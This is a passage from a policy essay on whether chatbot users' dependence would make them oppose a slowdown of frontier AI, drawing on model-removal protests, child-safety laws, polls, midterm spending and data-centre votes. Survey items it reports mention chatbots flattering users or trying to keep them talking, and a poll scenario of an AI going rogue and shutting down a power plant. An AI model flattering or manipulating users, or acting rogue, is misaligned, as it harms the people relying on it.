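| GPT-4o removed, August 2025 | 15 months | 381 accounts in nine days, counting English posts only | Back within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | 21 months | Peak of a campaign involving 6,270 accounts | OpenAI went ahead |
| Fable 5 limited for AI research, June 2026 | New product | Researchers and developers, number unknown | Anthropic backed down by the next day |
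| Fable 5 suspended, June 2026 | 3 days | 126 signatures from security specialists; apparently 49 on a public petition | Order lifted after 18 days |
| Fable 5 due to leave subscriptions, July 2026 | About a week after its return | Subscribers, number unknown | Stayed in more expensive plans |
| OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, August to October 2026 | Never | Unclear | OpenAI went ahead |

The longest protest concerned the model that people had used for longest, as we would expect if taking something away angers people more than failing to give them something new. The counts are not strictly comparable, because posting on X takes less commitment than signing one's name to a letter to a cabinet secretary. But 6,270 accounts kept a campaign going for eight months over a model that newer ones had surpassed, while the suspension of Anthropic's most powerful public model appears to have prompted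 few people outside the security profession to protest.

The motives fit the distinction less neatly. Attachment, which takes time to form, drove much of #keep4o. The security specialists wanted a tool for their work and a fair procedure, and three days had been enough for them to decide that the tool was worth defending. The researchers who objected in June had lost nothing. Most of these protests share a complaint that a decision was made without consulting the people affected, and without proper warning or without good reasons. A slowdown could avoid some of that anger if legislators debated it openly and announced it well in advance, but notice doesn't guarantee this, since February's protest came after two weeks' warning.

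The size of a protest did not determine its success. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after a few days of customer complaints, but it held firm the following February against a larger campaign. By then most people had moved to newer models, and the company had added settings that made those models warmer. Restoring GPT-4o in August was relatively easy for OpenAI, whereas a government would find it much harder to repeal a law slowing AI within a week of passing it.

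### Why a slowdown could go differently

Companies made most of these decisions, so unhappy users blamed companies. They had no reason to change their minds about AI policy, and neither Lai nor Wu asked them about it. Only the Fable 5 order came from a government, and it formally applied only to foreigners. If a law left Americans with worse chatbots for years, they would have a politician to blame and time to organise.

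The losses were also mild. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users' existing conversations continued on newer models. Developers could still reach versions of it through OpenAI's API, and business customers kept it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page. During the suspension, Claude's users could still use older Claude models or turn to ChatGPT. None of these cases resembles an order to switch off every chatbot above a certain size.

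By a rough calculation, the reaction to such an order could be much larger. If about 900,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o each day at the end, the 6,270 accounts that campaigned for it equal about 0.7% of that number. If the same share of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots protested about losing them, about 900,000 accounts would be posting. The true rate might be much lower, since the people who stayed with GPT-4o were unusually attached to it, or higher, since people who lost every chatbot would have nothing to switch to.

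That last possibility matters because people are more likely to protest when leaving is difficult. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for the two responses, "exit" (leaving for a competitor) and "voice" (staying to complain). Many #keep4o campaigners believed that their companion could exist only on GPT-4o, and only 2% of the posts Wu sorted were mainly about alternatives. Claude subscribers in July could go to OpenAI instead.

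If a slowdown bound only American companies, users could switch to other models, probably Chinese open-weight ones, which might reduce both the protest and the slowdown's effect. Under a worldwide slowdown, users would have no better chatbot to switch to, and those who minded would have to complain to the governments responsible. But if the policy left existing models running, they would be asking for models they had never used, and the one clear protest of that kind came from people who build AI for a living.

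## Why heavy users accept child-safety and companion-chatbot rules

Legislators have already restricted chatbots that people use, and few users seem to have protested. Since 2025 California and New York have passed laws on how chatbots interact with children, and some of the requirements also apply to conversations with adults. Most of the objections on record come from trade groups, think tanks and civil liberties organisations. These laws change existing products, which a pause on training would not. If dependence made people resist any restraint on AI, the laws should have provoked more anger than a pause would.

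Heavy users' silence about these laws is weak evidence that they accept them, because many may not know the laws exist. Most voters tell pollsters they support such rules, but no pollster seems to have published heavy users' answers separately. The case that heavy users accept the rules therefore depends on what they lose under the rules and how closely their own complaints about chatbots match what the laws forbid.

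### What the rules require

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CalMatters (2025), chatbot companies, including OpenAI, must look for signs of suicidal thinking and refer at-risk users to outside help. They must also tell users that the replies are artificially generated and take "reasonable measures" to keep sexually explicit content from children. Companies must remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and users who can show injury from a violation have a limited right to sue, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*.

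Hours after signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* describes that bill as barring companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that he worried such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors.

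In September 2026, California's governor signed Adam's Law (SB 1119). The law requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, assess risks every year and notify parents when a child switches off safety settings, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to tell every user, adult or child, that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. On 28 October 2026, during her re-election campaign, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for under-18s. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" and bans 12 features. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot talking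 with a child may not suggest that it has emotions, claim a personal relationship with the child, present personal opinions, flatter, or use personal matters the child shared more than 12 hours earlier.

Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000. New York's attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, and the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties. The amended RAISE Act contains no power to seek injunctions, so New York has stronger enforcement powers against a chatbot that flatters teenagers than against a frontier model that fails its developer's own safety tests.

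The main federal proposal is Republican senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, require all chatbots to verify users' ages and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots have sexual conversations with minors or solicit self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 at the end of April, Medill reported. In late June it was still awaiting a full Senate vote, and by 10 November Congress had not enacted a chatbot bill, according to CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*.

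Some companies have set their own limits. Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them. China has gone further and regulated human-like AI services, with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before then, the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies were about to switch off custom human-like agents, which adults also used.

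| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Main limit | What adults give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | In force | Self-harm protocols; reminders for children | Almost nothing |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed in September 2026 | Child-safety audits; notices to parents | Almost nothing |
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force | Reminders every three hours | An occasional interruption |
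| New York's 2026 law for minors | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Twelve features barred for under-18s | An age check, or else those features |
| GUARD Act | Bill awaiting a Senate vote | Companions barred for under-18s | An age check |
| Character.AI's policy | Company rule | No open-ended chat for under-18s | An age check for some users |
| China's rules | In force | Limits on human-like services | Custom human-like agents from ByteDance and Alibaba |

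### What voters support

The largest poll on these questions comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 voters, with a national sample and larger samples in six states. About 80% wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children. The institute has a position to defend, but its researchers say they aimed for neutral wording, and several respondents complained that the questions favoured the AI industry.

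Support shrinks as the rule gets stricter. In the same survey, 63% opposed children having AI friends or companions, but 23% would allow it in exceptional cases, so about 40% seem to oppose it without exception. Another 30% thought AI companions were all right if they did not replace human friends. The GUARD Act's ban is therefore much less popular than liability, even though both aim to protect children. Polls about frontier AI show a similar decline in support from "careful" development to "strict" rules.

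Toscano and Stone found that 39% of parents with children at home worried about how technology is changing childhood, compared with 51% who worried about their children's health and wellness and 50% about their safety from crime. So chatbots are unlikely to be most parents' main concern, and support for the rules must extend well beyond the parents who are most anxious about technology. Toscano and Stone did not report parents' views of the rules separately.

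The published results don't show how AI users answered, but gaps in other polls allow an estimate. On Annenberg's question about regulation, the gap between heavy and light users was seven points. If heavy users' support for liability is seven points below everyone else's, heavy users are 34% of voters, and overall support is 80%, then about 75% of heavy users support liability. Annenberg found the widest gaps in expectations of AI's effect on the country. If the gaps on liability are that wide, about 70% of heavy users still support it.

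That estimate is for frequent users in general, and a smaller group among them could have far more at stake. The companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center would lose more than programmers under a rule on flattery or memory. Some of their answers suggest they would welcome one: 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, 27% that it sometimes wants to keep them talking, and 15% that it sometimes makes them feel less in touch with reality. But 55% said that AI validates their feelings, and 59% that it gives them the support they need. A law that made companions less agreeable would remove something many of these users value along with something that bothers some of them.

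### Why users might go along with the rules

The simplest explanation is that these rules restrict children, while only adults vote on them. According to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026), the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 86% of children aged 9 to 17 interact with AI, about a quarter do so daily, and 37% have used chatbots to discuss feelings or personal problems. Under the New York law, a 15-year-old in Buffalo who tells a chatbot about a long quarrel with her friends will have to explain it again each day from January.

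If this explanation is right, adults should object when a safety measure changes their own chatbot. The GPT-4o campaign is some evidence that they do, since some of its demands concerned changes in how the model behaved. New York's reminders also apply to adults and seem to have caused no comparable protest, but a reminder every three hours barely inconveniences an adult. This evidence suggests that adults accept trivial restrictions on themselves and much heavier ones on children, but that some attached users will oppose any restriction on adults that is more than trivial.

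Heavy users may also accept these rules because the harm is concrete and has known victims. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, and his father told a Senate committee that a "homework helper" had turned into "a suicide coach". At the same hearing, Megan Garcia described the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, after a relationship with a chatbot that acted as his girlfriend. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office, parents like these were in the room when the Judiciary Committee voted on the GUARD Act. It is hard for a senator to vote no in front of such parents, and it may be just as hard for a chatbot user to feel strongly that the parents are wrong.

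But known victims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a law. Illinois legislators passed their frontier AI law almost unanimously with no teenager's death to cite. Congress has heard testimony from bereaved families for years and still hasn't agreed on a law. In the autumn, Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* reported that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a quick vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, which mostly concerns online platforms. He argued that it would push companies to restrict lawful speech. The House passed its own package in June, but 117 members voted against it, 85 of them Democrats. Victims make a problem hard to ignore, but people who agree on the problem can still disagree about the remedy.

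Heavy users also accept these rules because none of the American ones takes a chatbot away from an adult who is willing to prove their age. New York's law for minors exempts systems that businesses use internally or for employee productivity, as well as customer-service bots that can't stray from their subject. It therefore doesn't affect functional reliance on an employer's chatbot, which is probably the most common strong form of dependence. Newsom's veto suggests that politicians see a complete loss of access as a different matter, even when it would affect only children.

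Finally, users may regard the rules as protection for themselves. In an earlier poll by the Institute for Family Studies, Americans supported, by nine to one, legally requiring chatbots to serve their users' best interests. That requirement would cover adults, so the poll is better evidence of users' attitudes to their own products than any question about children. But the requirement was easy to support because the question described a benefit and no drawback. Someone who likes the idea in general may feel differently when her chatbot ends a conversation at midnight for her own good.

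Of these explanations, the distribution of burdens fits the evidence best. It explains the lack of protest over reminders and audits, the anger over GPT-4o and the fall in support for outright bans. Protection probably explains why support is so high to begin with.

### When adults do pay

Rules for children most often affect adults through age checks. Under New York's new law, a company must treat users as minors until it establishes that they are adults, and it can accept a user's stated age only if that age is under 18. An adult who refuses the check gets the children's version, in which the chatbot does not remember the health worries he mentioned last week. The law softens this by requiring companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information immediately after the check.

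For attached users, the main drawback is to their privacy. Of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's companion users, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had much trust that their conversations were private. An identity check on the same account could make those people more guarded or drive them to a service that doesn't require one. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accuses Hawley's bill of "importing the worst features" of existing age-verification systems. Both children's online safety bills in Congress disclaim any duty to verify ages, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies would do so anyway to find out which users are minors.

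Voters may accept these checks more readily than civil liberties groups do. Toscano and Stone found that rules for AI companions were about as popular as age verification for pornography sites, which also requires adults to prove their age. But respondents might be picturing a teenager being refused access rather than having to show their own driving licence. New York will be a better test from January, when adults who use chatbots for ordinary things start facing the checks. Most will probably grumble and comply, as they do with other online checks. If many instead complain to legislators, that would show that even a small inconvenience can turn users against a safety rule they had supported.

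China is the harder case because the feature itself was due to disappear. Users of any age who had spent months shaping an agent's personality would lose it, much as GPT-4o's users lost theirs. It is unclear how Chinese users reacted. Calm acceptance would be strong evidence that dependence need not produce opposition, but a lack of public protest would prove little, since the government restricts protest and censors criticism online.

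A company can also remove a feature for everyone because that is easier than working out who may have it. ByteDance and Alibaba may have removed features for that reason, and American companies could do the same. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined, making it unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". With fines of up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious company might make its chatbot colder for every New Yorker. Adults would then be affected by a rule that formally exempts them, and they might well blame the state.

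### Whether the support carries over to a slowdown

The best evidence that it does comes from five scenarios in which Toscano and Stone asked whether an AI company should face "major financial fines or penalties".

| Scenario | Support for major fines or penalties |
| --- | --- |
| AI convinces a depressed teenager to die by suicide | 70% |
| AI gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
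| AI causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| AI gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue system, which most know only from the news or fiction, as for a harm that has happened to named children. They were not agreeing with everything, since support fell to 43% for bad study help. People therefore seem to hold a company no less responsible when a harm is remote. The same distrust of companies appears in both debates. Speaking about chips in December, Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why Congress must regulate. Child-safety campaigners make much the same case about chatbots.

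However, users can support fining a company over a citywide blackout without giving anything up, because the company would be fined only if the blackout happened. A slowdown would make users wait for the next model even if that model would never have hurt anyone. The 69% figure therefore measures support for accountability and is weak evidence of willingness to wait.

Adults can also support a rule for minors without being subject to it, while a slowdown would delay upgrades for its supporters along with everyone else. Opponents of child-safety rules have little to offer the public, since only 8% of Toscano and Stone's respondents thought that chatbots can be good friends and companions for children. A slowdown, however, would delay things that people want. When the researchers showed voters an unattributed statement by Sam Altman about the enormous gains that AI will bring through faster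 scientific progress, 38% agreed and 18% disagreed. Campaigners against a slowdown would therefore have a much more appealing argument than campaigners for AI girlfriends.

Child-safety rules also differ from a slowdown in that they don't depend on other countries. New York can protect a child in Buffalo whatever China does. If the United States alone slowed frontier training, Americans would give up some AI progress and might be no safer, and officials already use that argument against a pause. A parent can also check whether a child-safety rule is working by looking at the child's phone, but voters would have to take experts' word that a slowdown had prevented anything.

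Concern for children may explain much of the support, in which case little of it would transfer to slowing frontier AI. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) describes the nearly 100 state chatbot bills as the latest example of a reflexive response to every new technology. Voters like rules for AI companies about as much as they like taking smartphones out of schools, which fits this explanation. The main evidence against this explanation is the power-plant result, because that question doesn't mention children.

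Party politics, like the differences in cost, favours child-safety rules over a pause in AI development. Both Trump and Harris voters told Toscano and Stone that they would favour candidates who make AI companies liable for harm to children. Democrats opposed faster permits for data-centre power plants, a question closer to the pace of AI, while Republicans were roughly neutral. The GUARD Act, led by Hawley, a Republican, has 19 co-sponsors from both parties, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left. The latter bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public from AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Safety standards for frontier models do have backers in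 both parties, so the agreement over children may extend to those standards, but it does not yet extend to a pause.

Popular child-safety laws could make a slowdown less likely. A governor who wants to be seen acting on AI can sign a companion-chatbot bill that has little effect on adult users. OpenAI publicly supported California's. Voters who want "more regulation" may then feel that they have it. But the laws also give state officials practice at auditing AI companies and taking them to court, so a proposal to do the same for frontier models will seem less novel.

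## Whether users act politically as users

The argument's fifth premise is that users who turn against a slowdown will act politically on that view. Few people seem to have voted, lobbied or given money as chatbot users so far, but that may only mean that nobody has threatened their chatbots. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are an imperfect test because nobody was voting on a slowdown of frontier AI, but they show how much AI mattered to voters and who had organised around it.

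### Why a large group can be weak

Suppose a two-year delay would cost each of the roughly 130 million American adults who use chatbots the equivalent of $50, or $6.5 billion in total. Hardly any of them would give up a weekend to campaign over $50, especially since they would gain just as much from a successful campaign if they stayed home. By contrast, a company that stood to lose $1 billion would quickly hire lobbyists. Political scientists call this a collective-action problem, and it helps explain why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little to lose.

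Some large groups overcome the problem, and gun owners are the usual American example. Many care enough about gun laws to base their votes on them and see gun ownership as part of their identity, and the National Rifle Association warns them when a bill threatens their interests.

Chatbot users have little of that shared identity. They make up about half of the country's adults and range from people who look up recipes to programmers who run agents all day. Party matters far more than chatbot use. In Annenberg's summer survey, the gap between the parties on regulating AI was about three times as wide as the gap between heavy and light users. Programmers and security specialists are an exception, because they already had a professional identity and networks when Anthropic restricted or lost a model they wanted.

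The largest political campaign aimed at ChatGPT's users may be QuitGPT, which urged them to boycott the chatbot. Futurism's *Campaign Urges Users to Quit ChatGPT Over OpenAI's Support for Trump* reports that the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters. The organisers objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC and that the federal immigration agency, ICE, used a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. They also accused the chatbot of fostering dependence.

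The boycott's organisers supplied the figure of 700,000 supporters, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT. Those who left ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot, so the boycott doesn't show that people would give up chatbots for a cause. Even so, the organisers' count is over a hundred times the number of accounts in the #keep4o campaign, and some users clearly cared more about their politics than about their chatbot.

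### How much AI weighed with voters

Estimates of how many Americans voted with AI in mind range from 1% to 57%, depending on the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) compares several polls taken around election day. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills 2026) quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI was "literally the bottom option".

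| Poll | What voters were answering | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered in their vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| TrueDot.ai, other half | Whether those positions influenced their vote at all and, if so, how much | 33% influenced |
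| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai | The most important issue in their vote | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
| Cygnal | What drove their vote | 1% AI, last on the list |

The most useful comparison comes from TrueDot's survey, which randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. TrueDot asked one half directly how much data centres had influenced them, but first gave the other half a chance to say that data centres hadn't influenced them. The share reporting any influence was 24 points lower in the second half. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but its sponsorship can't easily explain a gap between two random halves of the same sample.

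Roughly a third of voters took data centres into account, and perhaps 1–3% voted primarily on AI or data centres. In the NBC poll, far more voters called government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) crucial or major factors. Before the election, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy also came first in Pew's polling, and *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) described an AP-NORC survey that put living costs well ahead of AI.

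None of these questions separates people who voted against AI from people who voted to defend it, and only the second group could be evidence for the fifth premise. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, AI's strongest critics outnumbered its strongest admirers by more than eight to one. If Cygnal's 1% splits the same way, about one voter in a thousand went to the polls mainly to defend AI. This guess is very rough because 1% of a poll of 1,000 people is only ten people. To make up for its small size, a bloc of dependent users would have to vote almost entirely on AI, and hardly anyone seems to be doing that yet.

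Voters can still care about AI when it isn't among their top issues. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. By election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good.

Party loyalty often outweighed opposition to data centres. In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community, but *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that these opponents still voted mostly for Republican candidates. If a data centre in their community doesn't change many people's votes, a delayed chatbot upgrade is unlikely to change them either.

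### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with Brockman and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

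NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The tracker Tech Influence Watch counted a lower total, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, perhaps because it leaves out state races and other spending. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

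Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in uncalled races when NDTV Profit reported the results, while ten of Public First's 17 won. But Leading the Future gave heavily to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it. Sledge calculated from federal filings that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

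The networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. His loss was a warning to legislators who write AI laws, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result didn't put an opponent of regulation in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

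The advertisements against Bores are some of the best evidence on whether chatbot users act politically as users. Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that they accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company. Leading the Future opposed Bores over AI regulation but attacked him over immigration. If its strategists had thought that Manhattan's many ChatGPT users would punish a candidate for regulating AI, they would presumably have told voters about the RAISE Act. Immigration may have been the stronger attack in a Democratic primary, and the act would not have taken anyone's chatbot away. Still, the strategists had millions to spend and chose not to appeal to voters as chatbot users.

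In the general election, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so the spending may have made little difference to the result.

The network also struggled to keep its allies. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

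Groups on the other side had mixed results too. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC started in June to counter industry spending, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

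Wealthy donors and companies fund these networks, which aren't membership organisations. A freelancer who fears losing her chatbot has no obvious group to join.

### Whether companies have called on their users

A chatbot company could quickly organise its users by putting a message in front of them. TikTok tried this in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. It urged its American users to call their representatives, and many did. Less than a week later the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65. The calls may even have strengthened some members' support for the bill, since they were already worried about the app's influence over Americans.

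Suspicion that OpenAI might do something similar centres on Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. He helped Airbnb fight local housing rules while the company was helping its hosts form clubs to lobby city governments. He then set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections. Lapowsky reports that Leading the Future copied Fairshake's model and started with Lehane's input, and *The Information* has said that he informally advises it.

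OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded political committee. It also says that it neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations", and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. The statement allows employees to advise political groups privately, so Lehane's reported advice would not contradict the claim that OpenAI doesn't direct the network. That advice is harder to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI has no visibility into the network's operations.

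The same statement criticises "astroturfing", passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. No appeal from OpenAI asking ChatGPT users to contact lawmakers seems to have made the news. That is weak evidence that none exists, since the company could message a few thousand subscribers in one state without attracting much attention. The industry can also campaign less visibly through Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, which can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). There is no evidence that the nonprofit has used this ability to pose as a movement of chatbot users.

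For now OpenAI has less reason to rally its users. In September Lehane asked Congress for binding safety rules on the most powerful models, and the company endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI would be most tempted to appeal to users against a law that capped training or stopped new data centres, because such a law would threaten its business far more than the rules it now supports.

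Airbnb's hosts are also a poor guide to how ChatGPT's users would respond. Hosts earned rent through the service, so a city's limit on short lets cut their income directly. Among chatbot users, only the freelancers and small firms that depend on a chatbot for their income have a comparable stake.

### The neighbours

Unlike chatbot users, opponents of data centres have local decisions they can organise against. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed in the summer, but voters still overturned all four by about 80%.

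Lundry, who built a tracker of local votes on data centres, counted 47 measures in ten states. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. The elections site Ballotpedia counted 40 wins out of 41, presumably because it defined a data-centre measure more narrowly. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

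People who live near a proposed data centre already share an identity as neighbours. They know which council made the decision, and they can petition against it. Annenberg found that heavy chatbot users opposed local data centres almost as often as non-users did. Many of the people who voted against the buildings therefore probably use chatbots, but they voted as neighbours rather than as users.

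Buchanan saw this separation in focus groups. When he explained that data centres help run services such as satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those services already worked fine. "Why do we need more data centers?" he recalled them asking. People who reason this way would have little reason to oppose a slowdown that left existing products running.

Much of this anger has little to do with frontier AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 28% of Americans cited the environment when explaining their views in their own words, while 13% cited distrust of AI and its industry. Cheaper power or better sites could satisfy many opponents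 without delaying any models.

Opposition to data centres also weakens with distance. Stockton University found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 65% opposed one in their own town. Verasight's national poll found clearer opposition to building more data centres, so the gap may be smaller outside New Jersey. Still, a national halt would probably attract less support than the local votes imply.

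Politicians have nonetheless made data centers a campaign issue. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race by about five points after running ads that called his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among battleground voters, though Climate Power, which sponsored the poll, campaigns on the subject.

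It is uncertain how many votes this moved. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo describes, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had soured on Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. Abbott's defeat is also ambiguous evidence. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, he had already announced a stop to new state permits, so voters were choosing between two candidates who both promised some kind of halt.

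### Weak without any help from users

A slowdown could fail in Congress even if every chatbot user stayed silent. Leicht expected a pause to fail politically for reasons that don't involve users. He begins with its supporters, who come from the left of the Democratic Party and the populist right, like Sanders and Hawley. Ideas that these two flanks share, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have rarely become law, and the moderates who control the deciding votes are wary of looking radical.

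Leicht also thinks that moderates gain by opposing a pause. A senator who wants strict AI rules but fears seeming hostile to technology can condemn the pause to show that they aren't. A radical demand can make a milder one look reasonable, as campaigners often hope, but only if someone in the middle is offering the milder one. Leicht saw nobody offering a gentler pause.

His last objection is that Congress would probably pass a domestic pause before securing the international treaty that an effective pause needs. A treaty takes years, and politicians want a victory to show voters before the next presidential primaries. After a domestic pause, computing power, money and researchers would move abroad, giving the lead to countries outside American control.

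The midterms weaken part of this case. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning competitive races in Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania with the data-centre issue, which makes it hard to dismiss as a fringe cause. Abbott, a conservative governor, had also ordered a halt. But these politicians talked mostly about bills, land and power, and a halt to state permits can leave frontier training untouched. That fits Leicht's prediction that moderates would adopt the popular grievances and leave catastrophic risk aside. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the Newsweek webinar that a national ban on data centres would be a mistake because some places want the investment.

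Wiener and Rutinel could become the moderate wing that Leicht found missing, though the laws they wrote regulate AI rather than pause it. Any federal bill they support also has to pass the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. Forty-one senators can therefore block a slowdown, and donors, party loyalty or fear of China could each lead that many to do so without any pressure from chatbot users.

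## What could turn users for or against a slowdown

Most people who use chatbots today could manage without one, which limits how strongly they would oppose a slowdown. That would change if AI agents took over work that people's pay, medical care or schooling depends on.

### Agents in clinics, schools and offices

A clinic might use an AI agent to answer the phone, book appointments and deal with insurers, and after a year let two of its three receptionists go. If a law then forced the agent offline, calls would go unanswered and patients would wait longer, including those who have never used ChatGPT. The clinic could cite these patients when lobbying against the law. A school district that had bought tutoring software instead of hiring teaching assistants could cite parents in the same way.

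A pause on training would leave the clinic's agent running, but a shutdown order or a shortage of computing power might not. A very tight limit on fine-tuning could stop the agent's supplier from fixing a security flaw, and the clinic might then have to switch the agent off even though the law allowed it to keep running.

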